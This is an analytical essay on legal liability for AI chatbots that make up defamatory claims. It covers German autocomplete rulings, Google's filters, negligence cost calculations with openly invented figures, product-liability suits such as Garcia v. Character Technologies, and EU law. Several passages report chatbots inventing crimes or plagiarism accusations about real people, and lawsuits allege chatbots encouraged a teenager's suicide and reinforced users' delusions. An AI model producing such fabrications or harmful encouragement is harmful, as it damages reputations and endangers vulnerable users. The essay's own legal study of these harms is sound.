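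Chatbot users stand to lose more, because a blocked answer does not come with a list of pages. An operator that has blocked a claim about Marrask's criminal record should therefore still let the chatbot discuss his courses and his customers' complaints. The operator should also lift the block if a court later convicts him, so somebody has to keep the list of blocked claims up to date.

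## What must a provider build in before anyone complains?

Most courts that ruled against search companies over autocomplete let them wait for a complaint before acting. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) did so in 2013 because it doubted that Google could reasonably check every suggestion in advance, and because a damaging phrase could arise only if users searched in a certain way.

The second reason doesn't apply when a chatbot invents a conviction for Tobin Marrask, and he may never see the answer, so he may never complain. The Hamm appeal court thought a clinic should have stopped its chatbot from giving false answers about its two directors before putting it online. But a general chatbot has to answer questions about anybody. Any duty on its operator to take precautions for all those people would have to come from the general law of negligence, product liability or legislation.

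### What Google blocks without being asked

Google (2016) said in June of that year that it had designed autocomplete not to complete a person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. It had made the change "a while ago", after users said such suggestions appeared too often. In a later post, Google said it did not want people to form an impression of others "solely off predictions", which is close to the BGH's view of how users read a suggestion.

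Google added a tool for reporting bad suggestions in 2017. Until 2018, its ban on hateful suggestions covered only listed characteristics, such as race, religion and disability. In April 2018, Google announced that it would extend the ban to anything people could reasonably perceive as hateful or prejudiced towards a person or group. It also widened its rule on violence to cover suggestions that trivialize atrocities or disparage victims. It already barred sexually explicit suggestions unless they related to medicine, science or sex education. Google says its current rules also exclude suggestions that accuse someone of "serious malevolent acts" without well-established evidence. It allows exceptions, such as for suggestions that help people understand current events.

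Software applies these rules before a suggestion appears. Google says that if a bad suggestion still gets through and somebody reports it, the search for close variants can delay its removal.

So Google now screens billions of suggestions a day in advance. The BGH thought no filter could anticipate every injury to someone's reputation, and that is still true. But Google's software can drop the whole category of disparaging suggestions about named people without finding out whether Marrask is a fraud, and Google accepts that it will lose some harmless suggestions too. The names policy covers individuals, which may be why autocomplete was still suggesting *Betrugsmasche* (scam) for a publisher's online shop in 2026.

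A chatbot that followed the same rule could not explain why Richard Nixon resigned. Its operator needs a narrower precaution, such as having the chatbot state an accusation only if a source supports it. The autocomplete policy is still useful evidence. An operator has to recognize an accusation before it can check it, and the policy shows that Google can automatically recognize text that puts a damaging word beside a person's name.

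### How much care is reasonable?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but only if they owed the injured person a duty of care. The law professor Jane Bambauer warned in her 2023 essay *Negligent AI Speech* that the existing rules on duty could prove too broad for AI, too narrow, or both, depending on which analogies courts choose. A doctor who gives dangerous advice owes the patient a duty of care, but an American court held that the publisher of a book that misidentified poisonous mushrooms owed its readers no such duty. Bambauer also considered comparing AI programs to "wandering precocious children", whose parents may have to anticipate the trouble they get into.

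Bambauer concluded that courts should start by treating AI output like search results or mass media, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*. Bambauer was writing about physical injuries, and the comparison has different consequences in a defamation case. A newspaper may owe no duty to a reader who picks the wrong mushroom, but it has always had to answer for what it prints about other people. If a chatbot is like a newspaper, Marrask can argue about what a careful operator would have done without first arguing about whether a duty exists.

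American courts often approach that question with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an operator is considering an automatic check that withholds any accusation against a private individual unless the sources behind the answer support it. The figures below are invented.

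| Per month | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Answers about private individuals | 10,000,000 |
| Answers containing a false accusation (1 in 2,000) | 5,000 |
| Average harm per false accusation (1 in 50 costs its victim $10,000) | $200 |
| Answers containing any accusation, true or false | 200,000 |
| False accusations the check would stop (75%) | 3,750 |
| True accusations it would wrongly stop (10%) | 19,500 |

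The check would prevent 3,750 × $200 = $750,000 of harm a month. Running it would cost $2,000 at one cent per accusation. Users would also lose 19,500 pieces of accurate information, which adds $97,500 if each is worth $5 to them. The total burden of $99,500 is less than the harm prevented, so an operator that left out the check would be careless.

The result depends heavily on the $5 value assigned to each accurate warning that the check suppresses. If these warnings were worth more than about $38 each on average, the check would do more harm than good. Their value could easily be that high, since the average would be $40 if one in 50 would have saved a customer a $2,000 deposit. The operator could avoid most of this loss by showing the source's own words with a link when the check is inconclusive, instead of showing nothing.

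Limiting the check to accusations also matters, because checking all ten million answers at the same error rate would wrongly withhold about a million of them.

Competition gives an operator little reason to install such a check, because the person harmed is usually not the customer, and the customer may never learn that the answer was false. But as Bambauer pointed out, a small number of companies supply most of this text. One precaution at one company can therefore protect millions of people, which was never possible with careless talk on internet forums.

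Eugene Volokh favors allowing negligence claims, but he set out the case against them on The Volokh Conspiracy. Juries may sympathize with an injured individual and decide that even the best possible design is unreasonable because it let one false statement through. Each side will bring experts, and jurors are poorly placed to judge whose evidence is stronger. Companies might then remove useful features to avoid the expense of a trial. The calculation above partly supports this objection, because it depends on what accurate information is worth to users, and experts could reasonably disagree about that. Judges can reduce the danger by making claimants name a specific precaution at the outset. The NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* describes a related court brief by a New York University law clinic that opposes both blanket liability and blanket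 immunity. It adds that a company could also be negligent by failing to monitor its program's output after release.

### Can a chatbot have a design defect?

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, often without proof of negligence. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design, so every unit has it. In some American states, the claimant must also show a reasonable alternative design. Justia's *Design Defects Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* explains that the alternative must be practical and affordable, and must not defeat the product's purpose. For example, a saw without a blade would not qualify because it couldn't cut.

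Fault in defamation law depends on what the publisher knew or should have known, and Nina Brown, in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), thought this standard would be hard to apply to a chatbot or its developers. Brown proposed product liability either as a separate claim or as a way of judging fault within a defamation suit. According to Margot Kaminski's review of the article in Jotwell, the defects Brown had in mind were training a model on data full of falsehoods, favoring sensational content over accuracy, doing nothing to reduce fabricated statements, and releasing the model without testing it.

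Volokh suggested alternative designs in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. A program could check that a quotation exists before attributing it to someone. If that proved infeasible, it could stop using quotation marks outside fiction, because they signal to readers that the words are real. It could also recheck its answer whenever it appears to accuse somebody of misconduct. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for American law professors who had been convicted of crimes, it named one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations, then withdrew the claim when he asked for details, so a recheck would have caught the error. Comparing the claim with a source is safer, though, because a model that withdraws a false accusation when questioned may also withdraw a true one.

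The test doesn't require anyone to explain how an AI model produced a particular sentence. An expert could run the same 10,000 questions with and without a source check and count the false accusations. The test could therefore still be applied if AI developers argue, as National Law Review says they may, that no particular output comes from any particular piece of programming, so nobody can point to the part they should have designed differently. Marrask would still have to show that the check would probably have stopped the false accusation about him, which is a reason to choose a precaution with a high success rate.

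The ruling that did most to open this route came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character had encouraged him. The companies argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected its output.

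On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Among other things, Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and offered no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The judge held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design defects rather than from the "ideas or expressions within the app", since courts do not generally treat words and ideas as products. She also found that the defendants had a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

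Marrask could use the finding on duty, but he would have more trouble with the distinction between design and expression, because a false statement about him does harm only through what it says. He could argue that his real complaint is about a missing source check. Setzer's alleged injury also came from what the chatbot wrote, and the judge reasoned that the design had made those conversations possible. But if that is always enough, almost any complaint about words becomes a complaint about design, and excluding ideas and expressions means very little. A court could reasonably decline to go that far in a defamation case, since defamation law already covers harmful words.

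No higher court has had the chance to decide what a provider must build in before anyone complains. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) says the agreement was "in principle" and covered several families' suits. *It's Time for Accountability* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which argues for a statutory duty of care towards children, notes that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that October.

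Other courts are considering similar claims. On 3 February 2026, the California Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* brought together a group of suits against OpenAI, twelve according to National Law Review. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing. The order does not rule on the merits of these claims. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users, but the court would not treat those features as products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. A claimant may therefore do as well with ordinary negligence as with product liability. In October 2026 OpenAI argued in a Florida case that ChatGPT is not a product at all, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'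 Crime*.

Kaminski doubts that the Supreme Court would let public figures replace actual malice with a design-defect test, because in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) it required proof of the speaker's state of mind before threats could be punished. Similarly, in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court did not let a famous preacher avoid the actual malice requirement by suing for emotional distress. So Robby Starbuck would probably gain little by calling Google's AI defective. Brown's more modest suggestion, using design standards to decide whether a company was negligent, fits existing law better. It would help private claimants, including the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric if the courts confirm that it is a private figure.

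### How often are the answers wrong?

An operator can't weigh precautions without knowing how often its system makes false accusations, and published error rates don't measure this. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 broadcasters examine about 3,000 answers by four AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, cites a study that found Google's overviews regularly contain errors and claims that the cited pages don't support.

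In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false information in answer to 33% of test questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. The newer model also answered more of the questions correctly. OpenAI attributed both results to o3 making more claims overall. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous to reputations if it also guesses more often. Most such errors would be harmless, such as a wrong birthplace, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

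Language models are more likely to guess about the people whom defamation law protects most. Peter Henderson and colleagues explain that a model can write accurately about people who appear often in its training data, but may make a statistical guess about those who appear rarely. Politicians are well documented, and they have to prove actual malice to win a defamation case. A model is more likely to invent a biography of a financial trainer whom nobody has written about, and the trainer usually has to prove only negligence.

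Developers can train a model to decline to answer when it is uncertain. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions. One declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The other declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, so it made about two-thirds fewer errors with almost as many correct answers. OpenAI attributed the guessing partly to tests that give credit for a lucky guess but none for declining to answer. The comparison is probably the best evidence that a reasonable alternative design exists, though it tested trivia questions rather than accusations.

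Adding links is a less reliable safeguard. In Munich and Aachen, Google's answers linked to pages about somebody else, which probably made the claims look better supported than they were. Citations protect people like Marrask if the software checks them before the answer appears, as it does in the invented example, but not if the operator leaves the checking to readers.

Warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's suit, but their effect depends on the wording. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. These phrases expressed doubt about a particular answer, unlike a general disclaimer.

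Lidsky and Daves (2025), in *Inevitable Errors*, give warnings a larger role. They argue that fabricated statements are inevitable, and sometimes even desirable, so defamation law should leave some "breathing space" for them. Under their proposal, an AI company would have to warn users how common fabrications are and keep search records for a limited time so that claimants can prove harm to their reputation. Courts would treat a company that did both as a distributor of information, like a bookshop, which is generally liable only for defamatory material it knows or should know about. Users who carelessly spread a falsehood would be in the position of incompetent journalists.

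The duty to keep records is a good idea, because Marrask otherwise has little chance of finding the people who read about his conviction. The rest of the bargain favors companies too much. It would put them in roughly Google's position under the BGH's autocomplete ruling, in exchange for a warning that costs almost nothing. A bookshop deserves that protection because it did not write the books. It is also hard to see why an operator should be able to warn people about false accusations instead of letting the model decline to answer, if doing so could halve them.

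At a minimum, a court could expect companies to look for the problem. Volokh noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, published in 2023, discussed self-harm, hate speech and attack planning but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. American courts have accepted a manufacturer's failure to consider a risk as evidence of a design defect. An operator could take a sample of private individuals, ask its chatbot about each of them and count the crimes it invents. This would cost little and replace the most uncertain figure in the calculation with a measured one.

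### What does European law require?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems at first to help. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a case is technically complex, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective.

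But the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. It does not cover damage to reputation. Its recitals add that purely economic losses and invasions of privacy do not trigger liability by themselves, so Marrask would get nothing if he had lost only customers. Companies can't claim, so the Munich publishers would get nothing either.

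Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT described as a child murderer, would have an argument under the new directive if the story had made him ill. One obstacle would be that, under a recital, information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, which injured a reader who followed the advice. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the printed paper. An AI company would make the same argument about a chatbot's answer. The comparison is weaker for software whose whole function is to produce text, since a model that invents murders is arguably working badly as a product. No court has yet had to decide this under the new directive.

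The AI Act regulates companies without giving injured people a right to compensation. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The act requires accuracy only of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. A chatbot that answers questions about a trader normally falls outside that category. People can complain to a supervisory authority, and those affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask for an explanation.

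The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault caused the harm, but abandoned it in 2025. National law therefore still decides most of these disputes. To get damages in Germany, Marrask would have to show that the operator failed to take a precaution it should have taken.
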